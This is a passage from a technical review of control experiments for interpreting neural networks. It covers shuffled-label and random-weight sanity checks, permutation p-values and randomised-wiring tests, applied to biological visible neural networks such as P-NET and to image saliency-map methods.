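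Shuffling suits time series less well than the result suggests, because it also destroys the order of the series. Two unrelated series that both drift slowly, such as river flow and the price of bread, correlate by chance far more often than shuffled ones do, so a threshold taken from shuffled values is too low. The threshold is also too low when several samples come from one patient and the shuffle ignores this.

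Hidden nodes in an ordinary fully connected network are interchangeable, so the third hidden node in one run has no counterpart in the next, and a control score for "node 3" means little. In a visible neural network, the wiring ties each node to a particular gene or pathway, so each node can have its own control score.

*Permutation importance* (2010) applies label shuffling to random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees. These forests tend to give higher importance scores to categorical variables with many categories. Such variables have the same kind of advantage as a hub, because they give a tree more ways to split the examples, and some of those splits will fit any labels, even random ones. The method shuffles the labels repeatedly to measure how high each variable scores when it carries no information. It then compares the real score with the shuffled scores and uses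 the resulting p-value as the corrected importance.

Toxicologists call label shuffling y-randomisation and use it to check that a model has learned more than chance patterns. *Deep Neural Network Models for Predicting Chemically Induced Liver Toxicity Endpoints*, for example, compares the accuracy of the real model with that of models trained on shuffled outcomes. This check does not test whether the importance scores are biased.

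### Shuffled labels in DTox and P-NET

DTox was the first visible neural network whose developers compared its interpretations with those of networks trained on shuffled labels. Esser-Skala and Fortelny reviewed 25 biology-inspired models and found no other for which this was done. They found replicate networks for only one model, by van Hilten and colleagues, so none of the 25 had both safeguards.

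Shuffled labels and replicate seeds are both necessary. DTox's scores could correlate at −0.98 between two random seeds, and shuffled labels don't correct for this instability. A pathway can score higher than all its controls in one network, while a replicate with a different seed highlights another pathway.

Esser-Skala and Fortelny trained another 51 P-NET networks on random labels. The test AUC was close to 0.5, as expected with random labels. The node scores still differed within each layer, in a pattern that was reproducible across the 51 networks. Unlike the scores from deterministic inputs, they were on a similar scale to the scores from real data. Some of the nodes that ranked highest on real data also scored high on random labels, which suggests that the wiring contributes a good deal to their rank.

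The correlation with the real scores was 0.48, compared with 0.25 for deterministic inputs, and it was also higher within each layer. A linear relation therefore accounts for about 23% of the variance instead of 6%.

Shuffled labels avoid the main weaknesses of deterministic inputs, because each patient keeps their own sparse set of mutations and the task stays hard. If an architectural bias depends on these conditions, shuffled labels are more likely to reproduce it.

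But the higher correlation could also come from the inputs. A frequently mutated gene has an advantage under random labels, as in the $n^{3/2}$ example, and also under real labels. That would make the two sets of scores agree even if P-NET's wiring had no effect. The strong correlation of the control scores with reachability and betweenness is better evidence for the wiring, but it isn't conclusive either, because a pathway that receives information from more genes also receives more mutations.

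### One shuffle or fifty-one

Shuffled labels still correlate with some inputs by chance. If a gene is mutated in 100 patients and half of all labels are "metastatic", those patients' labels will split 60 to 40 or more unevenly in about one shuffle in 20. A network trained on such a shuffle will treat the gene as informative. A new shuffle removes this chance correlation and creates others.

It therefore matters whether each of the 51 networks had its own shuffle, which Esser-Skala and Fortelny don't specify. They describe randomly labelling the samples in P-NET's label file and then training with different seeds. The most natural reading is that all 51 networks shared one set of random labels, but the description would also fit a new set for each.

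If the networks shared one shuffle, they all learned the same chance correlations between inputs and labels. Some of the agreement between them would then come from those correlations, so agreement alone couldn't show that the architecture produced the ranking. Averaging over the 51 networks would remove the seed-to-seed variation but not these correlations. If each network had its own shuffle, the correlations would average out too, leaving the effects of the architecture and the input structure.

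Even on the less favourable reading, chance cannot explain the whole result. There is no reason to expect the chance associations in a random set of labels to follow reachability or to resemble the scores from real labels, so the correlations with both would be hard to explain if shared chance associations dominated. On that reading, the scores of individual genes would be the least trustworthy.

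*Latent circuit inference from heterogeneous neural responses during cognitive tasks* has a clearer design. The researchers fit small circuit models to neural responses recorded during a task. To test whether the inferred connections depend on those responses or only on the demands of the task, they shuffle the responses $N$ times and fit one model to each shuffle. The variation between the control models then includes randomness from both the shuffling and the fitting.

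### Permutation p-values

Separate shuffles also make it possible to attach a probability to a score. Let $S_j$ be the real score of node $j$ and $S_j^{(b)}$ its score in the network trained on shuffle $b$, for $b = 1, \dots, B$. The permutation p-value is

$$p_j = \frac{1 + \#\{\,b : S_j^{(b)} \ge S_j\,\}}{B + 1} .$$

The numerator counts the control scores at least as large as the real one. The formula adds one to both this count and the denominator because the real labelling is itself one of the possible orderings. If the labels had nothing to do with the inputs, the real score would be equally likely to take any of the $B + 1$ ranks, so it would rank highest with probability $1/(B+1)$. With 50 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is $1/51 \approx 0.0196$. If all the control networks share one shuffle, then $B = 1$ however many networks there are, and the p-value can't fall below 0.5.

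Some researchers calculate the p-value as the plain share of control scores that reach the real score, without adding one to the numerator and denominator. Mandel and Barnett do this in *Permutation-Based Hypothesis Testing for Neural Networks*, as does *VAE deep learning model with domain adaptation, transfer learning and harmonization*, a brain-imaging study that retrained its network 1,000 times after shuffling the order of the inputs. A feature that scores higher than every control then gets a p-value of zero, which no finite number of shuffles can justify and which passes every correction for multiple testing.

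Such a correction is unavoidable in a network of P-NET's size, which has 12,302 gene and pathway nodes to test. Even if the real labels were pure noise, about 241 of these nodes would beat all 50 of their controls. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests:

$$\frac{0.05}{12{,}302} \approx 0.0000041, \qquad B + 1 \ge \frac{12{,}302}{0.05} = 246{,}040 .$$

So a single node can pass only after about 246,000 shuffles, each with its own training run. At ten minutes per run, that would take one computer nearly five years. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is more lenient because it limits the expected proportion of false discoveries instead of the chance of any false discovery. But with 50 shuffles, it could accept P-NET nodes only if at least 4,825 passed together.

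Fitting a smooth curve to the 50 control scores and reading off the tail takes less computation, but it requires knowing the shape of the distribution about 4.5 standard deviations out, and 50 values contain almost no information about that. Testing fewer nodes is safer, and 399 shuffles are enough for 20 pathways chosen before looking at the scores. Another option is to record the highest score of any node in each shuffle and compare every real score with those maxima. This can reach 0.05 for the whole network with 19 shuffles. However, hubs would usually set the maximum, and a small pathway with a real signal would have little chance of beating it, so each score should first be expressed in standard deviations from that node's own control mean.

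The argument about ranks also requires computing the real and control scores in the same way. If the real score is an average over 51 replicates, each control score must be an average over 51 networks trained on one shuffle, so 50 shuffles require 2,550 networks.

A small p-value rejects only the null hypothesis that the labels are unrelated to all of the inputs. Suppose one gene drives the disease and belongs to a pathway with 200 others. The pathway's node can score higher than its controls because of that one gene, and other nodes may score higher than theirs because training on a real signal gave the network larger weights. The null hypothesis is false in both cases, but rejecting it doesn't answer a biologist's question about a particular node.

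Mandel and Barnett test individual features more directly. They shuffle one feature's values across the examples, leaving the labels and other features unchanged, then retrain the network and compare the mean squared gradient with respect to that feature. The other features keep their relation to the labels, so the network still has something real to learn. However, shuffling also removes the feature's correlation with the other features, and Mandel and Barnett name the assumption that there was no such correlation as a key drawback. For P-NET, 50 shuffles per gene would require training 461,450 networks. The test also has no direct equivalent for hidden nodes, because they have no column in the data to shuffle.

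Their test for nonlinear effects preserves those correlations. It fits a simpler model in which the feature of interest has a linear effect, shuffles only that model's residuals, and adds them back to its predictions. All inputs stay unchanged, and the other features keep their estimated effects on the outcome. In simulations, the test flagged a truly linear feature 5% of the time, the expected rate at that threshold, and detected four kinds of nonlinear effect 86% to 100% of the time.

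### Memorised labels and networks stopped early

A network with enough weights can memorize random labels, classifying nearly every training example correctly while doing no better than chance on new ones. The importance scores change during this training, so experimenters have to decide whether to train the control network that far.

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested attribution methods in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They trained image networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorised them, with training accuracy above 95% and test accuracy at chance. They then compared the pixel importance scores with those from networks trained on the true labels. If a method gives the same scores for both sets of networks, it can't be explaining the relation between images and labels.

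Plain gradients changed substantially when the network was trained on shuffled labels. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients at each ReLU, still highlighted most of the strokes of a handwritten digit. With integrated gradients and gradient times input, many scores changed sign but the digit stayed clearly visible. With a black baseline, both methods score the black background zero whatever the network has learned. Adebayo and colleagues warn that an analyst could mistake such a picture for a legitimate explanation.

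They count it as a failure of the method when scores persist after the labels become meaningless. Esser-Skala and Fortelny measure a similar effect as a bias of the network. The cause can be the architecture, the inputs or the attribution method, and label shuffling alone doesn't distinguish between them.

Thomas, Ré and Poldrack (2023), in *Benchmarking explanation methods for mental state decoding with deep learning models*, ran the same test on brain scans. They trained networks to recognise what a person was doing or feeling, such as moving a hand or looking at a face. Training on real labels lasted at most 100 passes through the data and stopped early if the validation error no longer improved. They ran 1,000 passes on shuffled labels to force memorisation.

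| Dataset | Classes | Chance accuracy | Training accuracy, shuffled labels | Validation accuracy, shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat and rejection | 2 | 50% | 94.9% | 55.3% |
| Movement | 5 | 20% | 76.0% | 22.5% |
| Working memory | 4 | 25% | 84.0% | 17.5% |

Thomas and colleagues say all three networks memorised the labels, although the movement network still got about a quarter of them wrong. The scores from gradients, guided backpropagation, guided GradCAM (a variant of guided backpropagation) and DeepLIFT SHAP changed most between real and shuffled labels. Standard DeepLIFT and integrated gradients changed less. Guided backpropagation therefore did well here after failing on images, so the outcome depends on the data, the network and the similarity measure as well as the method. The two sets of networks also differed in training length, so some of the change in scores may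 have come from the extra 900 passes.

The two-node example shows how much training length can matter. Node A still has two inputs and node B eight, but the ten inputs are now independent noise of equal size and the labels are random. A's activation then has variance 2 and B's has variance 8. Starting from zero, the first training step moves each outgoing weight by an amount typically proportional to the standard deviation of the node's activation, so B's weight moves twice as far as A's. Training to the best fit divides that amount by the variance, so A's weight typically ends up twice as large as B's.

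| Typical ratio, A to B | After one step | At the best fit |
|---|---|---|
| Outgoing weight (perturbation score) | 1 : 2 | 2 : 1 |
| Contribution to the output | 1 : 4 | 1 : 1 |

In a control stopped after one step, the hub contributes four times as much as the other node. In a fully trained control, the hub has no advantage, and it scores lower than the other node on the perturbation score. Two weights can't memorise a thousand labels, so a large network's scores may not change in the same way during training, but its control scores can depend on the stopping point for the same reason.

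By the argument about ranks, a p-value is valid only if every step of the real analysis is repeated on each shuffle, including the stopping rule and any tuning. If the real network stops training when its validation error stops falling, the control must use the same rule, even though this may end training almost at once on random labels. Training the control ten times as long would make the p-value invalid.

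The same rule can mislead when the goal is to estimate architectural bias. A control network that stops after a few steps has hardly moved from its starting weights, while the real network may have trained for much longer. Forcing the control to memorise the shuffled labels corrects the training length but changes what the network learns. To memorise the labels of a thousand patients, it has to learn what makes each patient unusual, such as a rare combination of mutations, and a node that receives information from many genes can detect such combinations more easily. A network trained on real labels can rely on patterns that many patients share, so memorisation may exaggerate the hub's advantage.

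The circuit study avoids the dilemma because its shuffle preserves the relation between the task's inputs and outputs, and its control models still perform the task with high accuracy. This isn't possible for P-NET, because its task is to predict the labels and shuffling them breaks that relation.

It isn't clear whether P-NET's control network had memorised the shuffled labels or barely learned anything. Esser-Skala and Fortelny report the test AUC, which would be about 0.5 in either case, but not the training accuracy. Saving the control scores at several points during training would show whether it matters when training stops. If a gene scores above its control at every point, the stopping rule can't be the reason, but if it does so only against the early controls, the result depends on when the control's training stopped.

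## Scores from networks with random weights

A random-weight control scores the same inputs again with an untrained network that has the same architecture and random weights. It needs no second training run, and it seems to measure architectural bias directly, because a network that has seen no data can't have learned anything from it. Researchers have mostly used this control, however, to judge attribution methods for images, which score every pixel and combine the scores into a picture called a saliency map.

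Adebayo and colleagues introduced the test in 2018, alongside their shuffled-label test. Everything a network learns ends up in its weights. If a map looks the same with random weights, they reasoned, it can't help an engineer find a fault in what the network has learned. They randomised the weights in three ways:

1. All at once, which leaves an untrained network.
2. From the top down, starting at the output and adding one layer at a time until no trained weights remain. They call this cascading randomisation.
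3. One layer at a time, keeping the trained weights everywhere else.

The largest network in the main experiments was Inception v3, which recognises objects in photographs. Its weights were randomised in 17 stages. Smaller networks were also tested on handwritten digits and pictures of clothes.

They measured the similarity of two maps in several ways. Spearman rank correlation sorts the pixels of each map by score and correlates their positions in the two lists. They computed it once with signed scores and once with absolute values. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares the means, variances and covariance of two maps in small patches. Histogram of oriented gradients (HOG) similarity records the directions of edges in each block of a map and correlates these records between the two maps. As a check, they compared gradient maps with pure noise, and every measure was within 0.002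 of zero.

Plain gradient scores changed when the weights were randomized, and so did those from GradCAM, which uses a late layer to score coarse regions of the image. Guided backpropagation and guided GradCAM scores did not change on any network or dataset, however many layers were randomized. For another network, which estimated children's ages from bone X-rays, the guided backpropagation map was virtually indistinguishable from that of a network with completely random weights.

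### Absolute values and integrated gradients

With integrated gradients and gradient times input, the outline of a bird stayed visible after several stages of Inception v3 had random weights, and the rank correlation of absolute scores stayed high. But the rank correlation of signed scores fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random, following the same curve as for the plain gradient.

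A linear model shows how both can be true. With a black baseline, integrated gradients gives each pixel its weight times its brightness. (Adebayo and colleagues give half this value because of an error in the integral.) Suppose two linear models with unrelated random weights score an image in which 80% of the pixels are black and the rest are equally bright, roughly like a handwritten digit. Every black pixel scores zero in both models. With absolute values, the black pixels tie for the bottom of both rankings and the bright ones fill the top 20% in unrelated orders, so the rank correlation is 0.98. With signed scores, about half of the bright pixels rank below the black ones and half above, at random, so the rank correlation is zero.

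The 0.98 comes entirely from the black pixels. Adebayo and colleagues found a similar effect when they multiplied images by random numbers instead of a gradient. The input's structure dominated the product, especially when most of the input was zero.

*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) cites a 2018 note by Sundararajan and Taly showing that integrated gradients passes the cascading test if the scores keep their signs. That is a fair defence of the signed scores, but it doesn't cover maps of absolute values, in which a viewer will see a bird whether or not the network has learned to recognise birds.

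Visible neural networks have the same problem, because the sign of a hidden node is arbitrary and researchers usually compare absolute scores. If the reference is zero, a gene that is not mutated, amplified or deleted in any patient scores zero under any weights. If there are many such genes, the scores from a trained and an untrained network would appear to agree.

### Edges from an untrained convolution

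Black pixels can't explain why plain gradients sometimes trace the outlines of objects in an untrained network. For that, Adebayo and colleagues analysed the simplest image network they could. It has a single convolution, an operation that slides one small grid of weights, called a filter, across the image and computes a weighted sum at each position. A ReLU follows, and the output is the total over all positions:

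$$l(x) = \sum_{i,j} \sigma\big((w * x)_{ij}\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the ReLU and $w$ is a 3 × 3 filter with weights $w_{kl}$ for $k, l \in \{-1, 0, 1\}$.

Away from the borders, each pixel $x_{ij}$ enters nine of the weighted sums. It enters the sum at position $(i+k, j+l)$ with weight $w_{kl}$. The ReLU passes a change on if that sum is positive or zero and blocks it if the sum is negative. Write $a_{ij} = 1$ where it passes the change on and $a_{ij} = 0$ where it blocks it. The chain rule then gives

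$$\frac{\partial l(x)}{\partial x_{ij}} = \sum_{k=-1}^{1} \sum_{l=-1}^{1} a_{i+k,\,j+l}\, w_{kl} .$$

The image affects this gradient only through the nine values of $a$ around the pixel. In an area of uniform brightness, these values are all equal, so every pixel there has the same gradient. Where the brightness changes, some of these values can switch, which changes the gradient.

In a one-dimensional example, the filter is (1, −2, 1) and the input is a long row of zeros followed by a long row of ones. The filter's output at each position is the left neighbour, minus twice the value itself, plus the right neighbour.

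| Position | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Filter output | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| $a$ | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient | 0 | −1 | 2 | −1 | 0 |

The gradient is (−1, 2, −1) at the step and zero everywhere else, apart from the ends of the row. A step from 0 to 0.01 gives the same result, because only the sign of the filter's output matters. The table uses a slope of 1 for the ReLU at zero. With a slope of 0, the gradient becomes (1, −2, 1), one position further left, and still marks the step.

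This filter is untrained, but its map looks like evidence that the network relies on the edge. The input determines where the pattern appears. The architecture makes the gradient depend on a small neighbourhood and applies the same filter everywhere. The weights also matter. A filter with three positive weights never has a negative output on this input, so every $a$ is 1, the gradient is flat, and the map doesn't show the step.

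Adebayo and colleagues tentatively suggest that a similar principle might hold for many stacked layers. An example in the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) fits that idea. SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of an image, passes the cascading test, but its map turns into a noisy map of the image's edges rather than pure noise.

An edge detector, a program that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a network or training data, is therefore a useful comparison. Adebayo and colleagues found that its output strikingly resembled some saliency maps, particularly those of guided backpropagation and its variants. Edges often coincide with the object a viewer expects the network to use, so the viewer can easily mistake them for evidence that the network uses it.

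### Architecture, input or attribution method

An importance map can stay much the same after the network's weights are randomised because the architecture produces the pattern, because the map reproduces structure in the input, or because the attribution method ignores the weights. Only the first of these is architectural bias. The test gives the same result in all three cases, so telling them apart requires further comparisons.

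If the architecture is responsible, a different architecture should give a different map of the same image under the same attribution method. Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, found a clear case of this when they randomised three object detectors and applied guided backpropagation, integrated gradients and smoothed versions of both. With one of the detectors, Faster R-CNN, the maps broke up into a checkerboard pattern, which can't have come from the input because the photograph contains no checkerboard. Under guided backpropagation, SSIM between the trained and random maps was high because both had this pattern, even though its centre had moved across the image.

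Guided backpropagation scored 1 out of 7 on their visual checklist for Faster R-CNN, 5 for the detector SSD and 7 for EfficientDet-D0. From a small sample of 15 images, they conclude that the result depends more on the network than on the attribution method. One reason is that EfficientDet-D0 has no ReLUs. Guided backpropagation differs from the plain gradient only at ReLUs, so the two methods are identical on that network.

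If the input is responsible, the pattern should appear without any network, as it did when Adebayo and colleagues multiplied images by random numbers.

Guided backpropagation on ReLU networks produces the maps that depend least on the network's weights. According to Adebayo and colleagues, Nie, Zhang and Patel showed theoretically in 2018 that under certain conditions these maps do not depend on the weights, particularly when the weights are Gaussian random numbers. The method seems to partly recover the input image instead.

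A network with one hidden layer is enough to see the mechanism. Give hidden node $k$ incoming weights $w_k$, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma_w$, and an outgoing weight $v_k$ of +1 or −1 at random. The node is active if $w_k \cdot x > 0$, which is more likely when its weights happen to resemble the image. The average incoming weights of the active nodes are therefore a faint copy of the image:

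$$E[\,w_k \mid w_k \cdot x > 0\,] = \sigma_w \sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\; \frac{x}{\lVert x \rVert} .$$

The plain gradient sums $v_k w_k$ over the active nodes. About half of these nodes have a positive $v_k$ and half a negative one, so the faint copies of the image cancel and leave noise. Guided backpropagation discards the nodes with a negative $v_k$. The remaining copies all add up with the same sign, while the noise partly averages out. For an image with 150 equally bright pixels, the copy becomes as strong as the noise at about 940 hidden nodes, and it grows clearer in wider layers.

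This explains why a network with random weights gives a recognisable picture. It doesn't prove that a trained network gives the same one, because trained weights are not independent random numbers.

### Whether the task decides the result

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that Adebayo and colleagues used tasks on which the test can't work. A picture of a handwritten digit contains only the digit, and most ImageNet photographs also show one centred object. In the digit picture, a correct map for the trained network highlights the digit, and a map for an untrained network may too because there is nothing else to highlight. The two maps then agree even if the attribution method is sensitive to the weights.

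In statistical terms, the task is a confounder, because it determines both the images and what the trained network learns from them. Yona and Greenfeld propose comparing trained and random networks separately for each task and averaging over the tasks that a given image could have come from:

$$\Lambda(x) = \sum_t \big( S(x; M_t) - S(x; M') \big) \Pr(T = t \mid X = x),$$

where $S$ is the map, $M_t$ is a network trained on task $t$, and $M'$ is a random one.

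They then built tasks in which the right answer depends on only part of the picture:

- In half of the digit images they deleted the bottom half, and the network had to say which images were incomplete. On intact digits, its guided backpropagation map clearly differed from the random network's.
- They added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each digit. One network learned to name the addition and another to name the digit, both with 99% accuracy. Each network's map highlighted the object that it had to name.
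- They put two small photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label. The trained network's map highlighted that one, while the random network's map covered both.

Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient passed all of these tests, so guided backpropagation can't be insensitive to the weights in every case. Chaszczewicz (2023) infers in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* that a failed test reflects a particular combination of network, task and method. The network's built-in tendencies can be strong enough to produce a map that looks like an explanation.

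But this doesn't make guided backpropagation safe on ordinary photographs. A doctor looking at a bone X-ray has one picture and one task, and on that task the random network's map was as convincing as the trained one's. Yona and Greenfeld also judged the differences by looking at example maps, and Adebayo and colleagues had warned against relying on visual inspection. Yona and Greenfeld's result does weaken the test as a way to choose between methods, because if every method can pass on a suitable task, passing is little reason to prefer one.

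### Noise passes, and some structure should survive

Binder and colleagues noticed that the cascading test ranks attribution methods in almost the reverse order of another common test, the occlusion test, which covers the highest-scoring regions of an image and measures how far the network's confidence falls. They ran the occlusion test on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, replacing the top 30 regions of each with blurred copies. Plain gradients, gradient times input and integrated gradients did substantially worse than guided backpropagation and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which divides the output among the nodes of each layer in proportion to their contributions. In the cascading test, those three methods did better than guided backpropagation.

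Part of the explanation is that noise lowers similarity. SSIM multiplies two factors. One compares the average scores of two patches, and the other measures how far their scores rise and fall together:

$$\frac{2\,\mathrm{cov}(A, B) + c}{\mathrm{var}(A) + \mathrm{var}(B) + c},$$

where $A$ and $B$ are the two patches and $c$ is a small constant. Binder and colleagues prove that, if the patch means are fixed and the covariance is not negative, the expected absolute value of SSIM is lowest when the covariance is zero. Unrelated noise has zero covariance, and the test treats low similarity as success. A useless method that ignored both the image and the network and returned fresh noise every time would get an almost perfect result. Gradients in deep ReLU networks behave much like noise, which gives them an advantage that has nothing to do with explaining the network.

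They also argue that a good map should stay partly the same when only some layers are randomised. If the trained lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, randomising the layers above them can't make the network respond to it, so the lake should score low before and after. In networks with skip connections, which carry a layer's input around the layer and add it to the output, part of the calculation also bypasses the random weights. When they randomised one late layer of ResNet-34, the network's outputs stayed strongly correlated with the original ones and the LRP map barely changed, as an accurate map should.

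Finally, strong activations tend to stay influential. Binder and colleagues consider two equally large groups of nodes with random outgoing weights, where every activation in one group is at least ten times as large as any in the other. They prove that the weaker group has at most about a 3% chance of making the larger positive contribution. Regions that strongly activate the trained lower layers will therefore usually dominate the map, even when the layers above are random.

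These arguments are convincing for cascading randomisation that stops partway, but they explain less once every layer is random, because no trained lower layers remain. The argument about strong activations then applies to bright pixels, so the input is responsible. Binder and colleagues concede that the occlusion test feeds the network partly implausible images and that the result depends on how the regions are altered. Blurring removes fine edges, so it may favour maps that highlight edges.

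They don't reject the basic requirement that a map should depend on the weights. They recommend using the test only to detect whether randomisation has any effect, not to rank the methods that pass.

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to fix the test with two new versions. The Smooth version uses sampling to reduce the influence of noise. The Efficient version measures how much more complex the map becomes when all the weights are random, instead of comparing maps. An earlier workshop paper, *Sanity Checks Revisited* (Hedström, 2023), reports that both changes made the results more reliable.

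Noise no longer scores well under the Efficient version, because a map that is already noise can't become much more complex. But the test could miss a change if a map highlights a different object after randomisation without becoming more complex. Neither repair shows whether the architecture or the input causes a pattern that survives randomisation.

### LIME and KernelSHAP in 2026

*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) applies the test to a wider set of methods, including two that use only the network's inputs and outputs. LIME divides the image into patches of similar pixels, called superpixels, then hides different combinations of them and fits a simple regression to the network's outputs. The number of superpixels depends on the image and on the algorithm that draws them (*When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, 2026). KernelSHAP, as used here, also hides combinations of superpixels and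 estimates how much each contributes to the output.

The experiment used 565 photographs and compared each trained network with a copy whose convolutional and linear layers had random weights. The table gives the results for VGG-16, a convolutional network, and ViT-B/16, a transformer that processes an image as a grid of square patches. The rank correlations use absolute scores.

| Method | VGG-16, rank | VGG-16, HOG | ViT-B/16, rank | ViT-B/16, HOG |
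|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.013 | 0.009 | −0.003 | 0.041 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.207 | 0.348 | 0.272 | 0.362 |
| LRP-ε | 0.341 | 0.457 | 0.165 | 0.300 |
| LIME | 0.257 | 0.864 | 0.248 | 0.861 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.075 | 0.868 | 0.131 | 0.867 |

LIME and KernelSHAP keep a HOG similarity of about 0.86 even though the network has lost what it learned, because the superpixels come from the image. All pixels in a superpixel get the same score, so the borders in the map are the superpixel borders, which are in the same place for both networks. HOG similarity measures the direction of these borders. The scores inside them did change, especially for KernelSHAP, since the rank correlations are low. The HOG similarity is therefore not evidence that KernelSHAP ignores the network, and the outlines in its maps shouldn't be taken as something the network found.

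On a third network, ResNet-50, both methods scored a perfect zero, but only because the randomised network's maps were blank. That network gave the same output whichever superpixels were hidden, and the researchers set the similarity of a blank map to zero by convention. A strongly negative score isn't a clean pass either. GradCAM++, a variant of GradCAM, had a rank correlation of −0.502 on ResNet-50, so pixels that ranked high in the trained network's map tended to rank low in the random network's.

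Two of the networks were only partly randomised. ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16 both kept their trained normalisation layers, which rescale activations, and ViT-B/16 also kept part of its attention mechanism and its position information. Some of the similarity on these two networks may come from their earlier training. The VGG-16 results don't have this problem.

*Playing the Network Backward* also tests the claim that a method ignores the network's weights if its map survives randomisation. It describes attribution as a distribution over paths that run backwards through the network, and measures the distance between the trained and random networks' distributions on a scale from 0 to 1. The distance rose from the first randomised layer and levelled off near the value for two unrelated random networks, which was at least 0.93 in every case. Yet on ViT-B/16, the maps from one form of LRP kept a rank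 correlation of 0.454, the highest of any method. The method therefore used the weights, but reducing the distribution to one score per pixel removed the difference. The researchers acknowledge that the map still does not help in debugging the network.

### Untrained networks as an estimate of architectural bias

Adebayo and colleagues remark that a map which survives randomisation may still contain useful information about the architecture. But the two-node network shows why the untrained network's score can't be used as a control score, an estimate of how much of the trained network's score comes from the wiring.

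In that example, node A sums two inputs and node B sums eight. Training on equally informative inputs gives B four times the outgoing weight of A. Before training, both outgoing weights come from the same distribution, so B has no such advantage. The only imbalance is in the activations, and it depends on how the programmer draws the starting weights. A common rule makes the variance of a node's incoming weights inversely proportional to its number of inputs. When all inputs are equal, this gives A and B the same typical activation.

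| Typical ratio, A to B | Untrained, incoming weights all 1 | Untrained, incoming weights scaled by the common rule | Trained on equal inputs, incoming weights all 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbation score | 1 : 1 | 1 : 1 | 1 : 4 |
| Contribution to the output | 1 : 4 | 1 : 1 | 1 : 16 |

With this starting rule, the untrained network would suggest that the wiring has no effect. Much of the bias arises only during training.

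Averaging scores over many random networks doesn't isolate architectural bias. Positive and negative starting weights are equally likely, so every random network has an equally likely counterpart with opposite output weights, which reverses the sign of every score. The average signed score of each node is therefore zero, whatever the wiring. Averaging absolute values avoids the zero but measures how much the scores vary between seeds, whereas architectural bias is the part that stays the same across seeds.

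The bias in a trained network also depends on its training data, as the noisy version of the two-node example showed. An untrained network's weights can't reflect this dependence. Binder and colleagues object more generally that a randomised network is implausible given the training data, and that it is unclear what we can learn from its scores about a network someone would use.

On images, subtracting the untrained network's score could even remove a correct result. A network that recognises road signs by their outlines relies on edges, and an untrained convolution may mark the same edges. The small difference between the two maps would then make the outlines seem unimportant, although the network uses them.

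## Networks with randomised wiring

A researcher can also keep the data and labels, replace the network's connections with random ones, and train the new network from scratch. If the rewired network predicts as well as the original and gives high scores to the same genes, the original connections made little difference to the network's accuracy or to which genes scored highly.

This control tests whether one particular wiring matters. It doesn't measure how much a node gains from having many connections, because the rewired network can have the same hubs. In the two-node example, node A sums two of ten equally informative inputs and node B sums the other eight. If the inputs are reassigned at random, with two still going to A and eight to B, node B supplies 94.1% of the output whichever inputs it gets. The real and rewired networks would have identical scores, although both have a large architectural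 bias.

### What a randomisation preserves

"Random wiring" can mean several things. Take three genes and three pathways, P, Q and R, with four of the nine possible connections present.

| Wiring | Connections | Connections of genes 1, 2, 3 | Connections of P, Q, R | Possible wirings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 1–P, 2–P, 2–Q, 3–R | 1, 2, 1 | 2, 1, 1 | |
| Random, same sparsity | 1–P, 1–Q, 1–R, 3–Q | 3, 0, 1 | 1, 2, 1 | 126 |
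| Random, same connections per pathway | 1–P, 3–P, 1–Q, 1–R | 3, 0, 1 | 2, 1, 1 | 27 |
| Random, same connections per gene and per pathway | 3–P, 2–P, 2–Q, 1–R | 1, 2, 1 | 2, 1, 1 | 5 |

Sparsity is the share of possible connections that are absent. A control that preserves only sparsity usually removes the hubs as well as the biological wiring. The random network that Glettig and colleagues compared with P-NET may be a control of this kind.

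The last row of the table comes from swapping the ends of two connections, so that 1–P and 3–R become 1–R and 3–P. Every gene and pathway keeps the same number of connections. A program repeats such swaps many times with randomly chosen pairs of connections, skipping any swap that would duplicate an existing connection. In a deeper network, the same procedure preserves the number of incoming and outgoing connections of every node.

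This strict control doesn't preserve reachability. Suppose a node in the next layer receives input from P and Q. In the real wiring, only genes 1 and 2 can reach it. Another of the five permitted wirings connects genes 1 and 3 to P, and gene 2 to Q and R, so all three genes can reach it. P-NET's scores correlated more strongly with reachability than with degree, so the control can change the property more closely related to the scores.

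### Fifteen pathway models and their random counterparts

Caranzano, Pancotti and colleagues (2025), in *Sparsity is All You Need*, suspected that pathway-based networks predict well because they are sparse, and that the biology in their connections adds little. They compared 15 published models with randomised versions, running each version 20 times on different splits of the data (80% training, 20% testing). Most of the models are visible neural networks. A few instead use pathways to arrange the input data, and the researchers randomised that arrangement.

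| Model | Task | Measure | Real pathways | Randomised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-NET | Metastatic or primary tumour | AUC | 0.899 | 0.887 to 0.896 |
| PASNet | Long or short survival | AUC | 0.600 | 0.608 |
| PINNet | Alzheimer's disease | AUC | 0.974 | 0.974 |
| PathDNN | Drug sensitivity | R² | 0.801 | 0.806 |
| DeepKEGG | Cancer recurrence | AUC | 0.892 | 0.897 |
| MPVNN | Survival time | C-index | 0.632 | 0.645 |

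The C-index is the probability that a model ranks two patients' risks in the right order. P-NET's AUC was 0.896 with random connections between genes and pathways, 0.887 with random connections among pathways, and 0.892 with both. The randomised versions of PathDNN, DeepKEGG and MPVNN did significantly better than the originals, and the other 12 models showed no significant difference. For five models, the researchers repeated the comparison with 30 different randomisations, which showed that the first one's results had not been unusually good by chance.

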